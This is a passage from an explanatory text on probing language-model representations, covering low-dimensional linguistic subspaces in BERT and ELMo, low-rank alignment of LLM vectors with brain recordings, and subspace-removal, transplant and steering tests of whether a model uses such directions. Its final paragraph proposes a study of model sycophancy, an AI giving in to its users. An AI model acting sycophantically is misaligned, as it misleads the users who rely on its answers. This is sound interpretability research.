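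Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, measured how many dimensions are needed to decode linguistic information from the word vectors of two early language models, ELMo and BERT. They projected the vectors into $d$ dimensions, trained a small nonlinear network (the probe) to predict a label from the projection, and found the smallest $d$ with accuracy within five percentage points of the best. Depending on the layer, 4 to 10 dimensions were enough to distinguish 45 parts of speech, and 3 to 6 were enough for the grammatical relation between two words. When they gave words arbitrary part-of-speech labels, the probe needed 26 to 256 dimensions. The low dimension is therefore specific to the linguistic labels and not a property of word vectors in general. It also depends on the probe, since a flexible enough network could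 distinguish 45 classes on a single line if each had its own interval.

Decodable information can also occupy far fewer dimensions than most of the variance does. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used language models' vectors for words to predict brain activity in three sets of recordings from people who heard those words in stories or a film. One method kept the principal components of the vectors, and another, reduced-rank regression, kept the directions that best predict the recordings. The regression came close to its best performance with a few tens of dimensions, or 1–3% of the number of coordinates, while the method using principal components generally needed hundreds.

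Directions learned from some participants also worked for a participant left out of the fitting, and partly for other datasets. They therefore reflect more than the quirks of one person's recordings, but this doesn't show that the language model uses them. The volume of the speech was easier to decode from the brain-predictive directions than from the same number of principal components, although the models received only a transcript. Paris and Finn suggest that these directions preserve features of the wording that vary with volume.

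The figure of a few tens may also be due more to the recordings than to the models. If a noisy recording contains only 20 reliable patterns of activity, a regression of rank 20 captures everything predictable in it, however many dimensions the language model uses. The low rank appeared even for a GPT-2 with random weights, so it does not depend on what the model has learned.

A probe's success at predicting grammar or brain activity is therefore not evidence that the model uses the directions the probe found. One way to test for use is to remove a subspace and see which behaviour gets worse. Hernandez and Andreas removed a four-dimensional subspace that distinguishes kinds of noun from BERT's last layer, at the position of a masked word. In sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", BERT became worse at choosing between "author" and "authors", but its choice between "is"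 and "are" hardly changed. Removing a three-dimensional verb subspace mainly affected the choice of verb instead. Each removal is a control for the other, showing that losing a few dimensions does not do general damage. The probability BERT gave to a noun in the subject's place also fell only slightly, from 85% to 82%.

The model may still use a subspace even if removing it has no effect, because another copy of the information can take over. Transplants, like those in the benchmark with continents, are a more specific test because researchers can predict which new answer should appear. Steering is weaker evidence because a large push may take the hidden state far outside its normal range, and it can also change other answers, as the pushes along rating axes did.

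The same tests could extend the newer studies. One could run a model from hidden states in which sycophancy can't be decoded and see whether it still gives in to its users. One could also remove 20 of the brain-predictive directions and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word, compared with removing 20 other directions with the same total variance.
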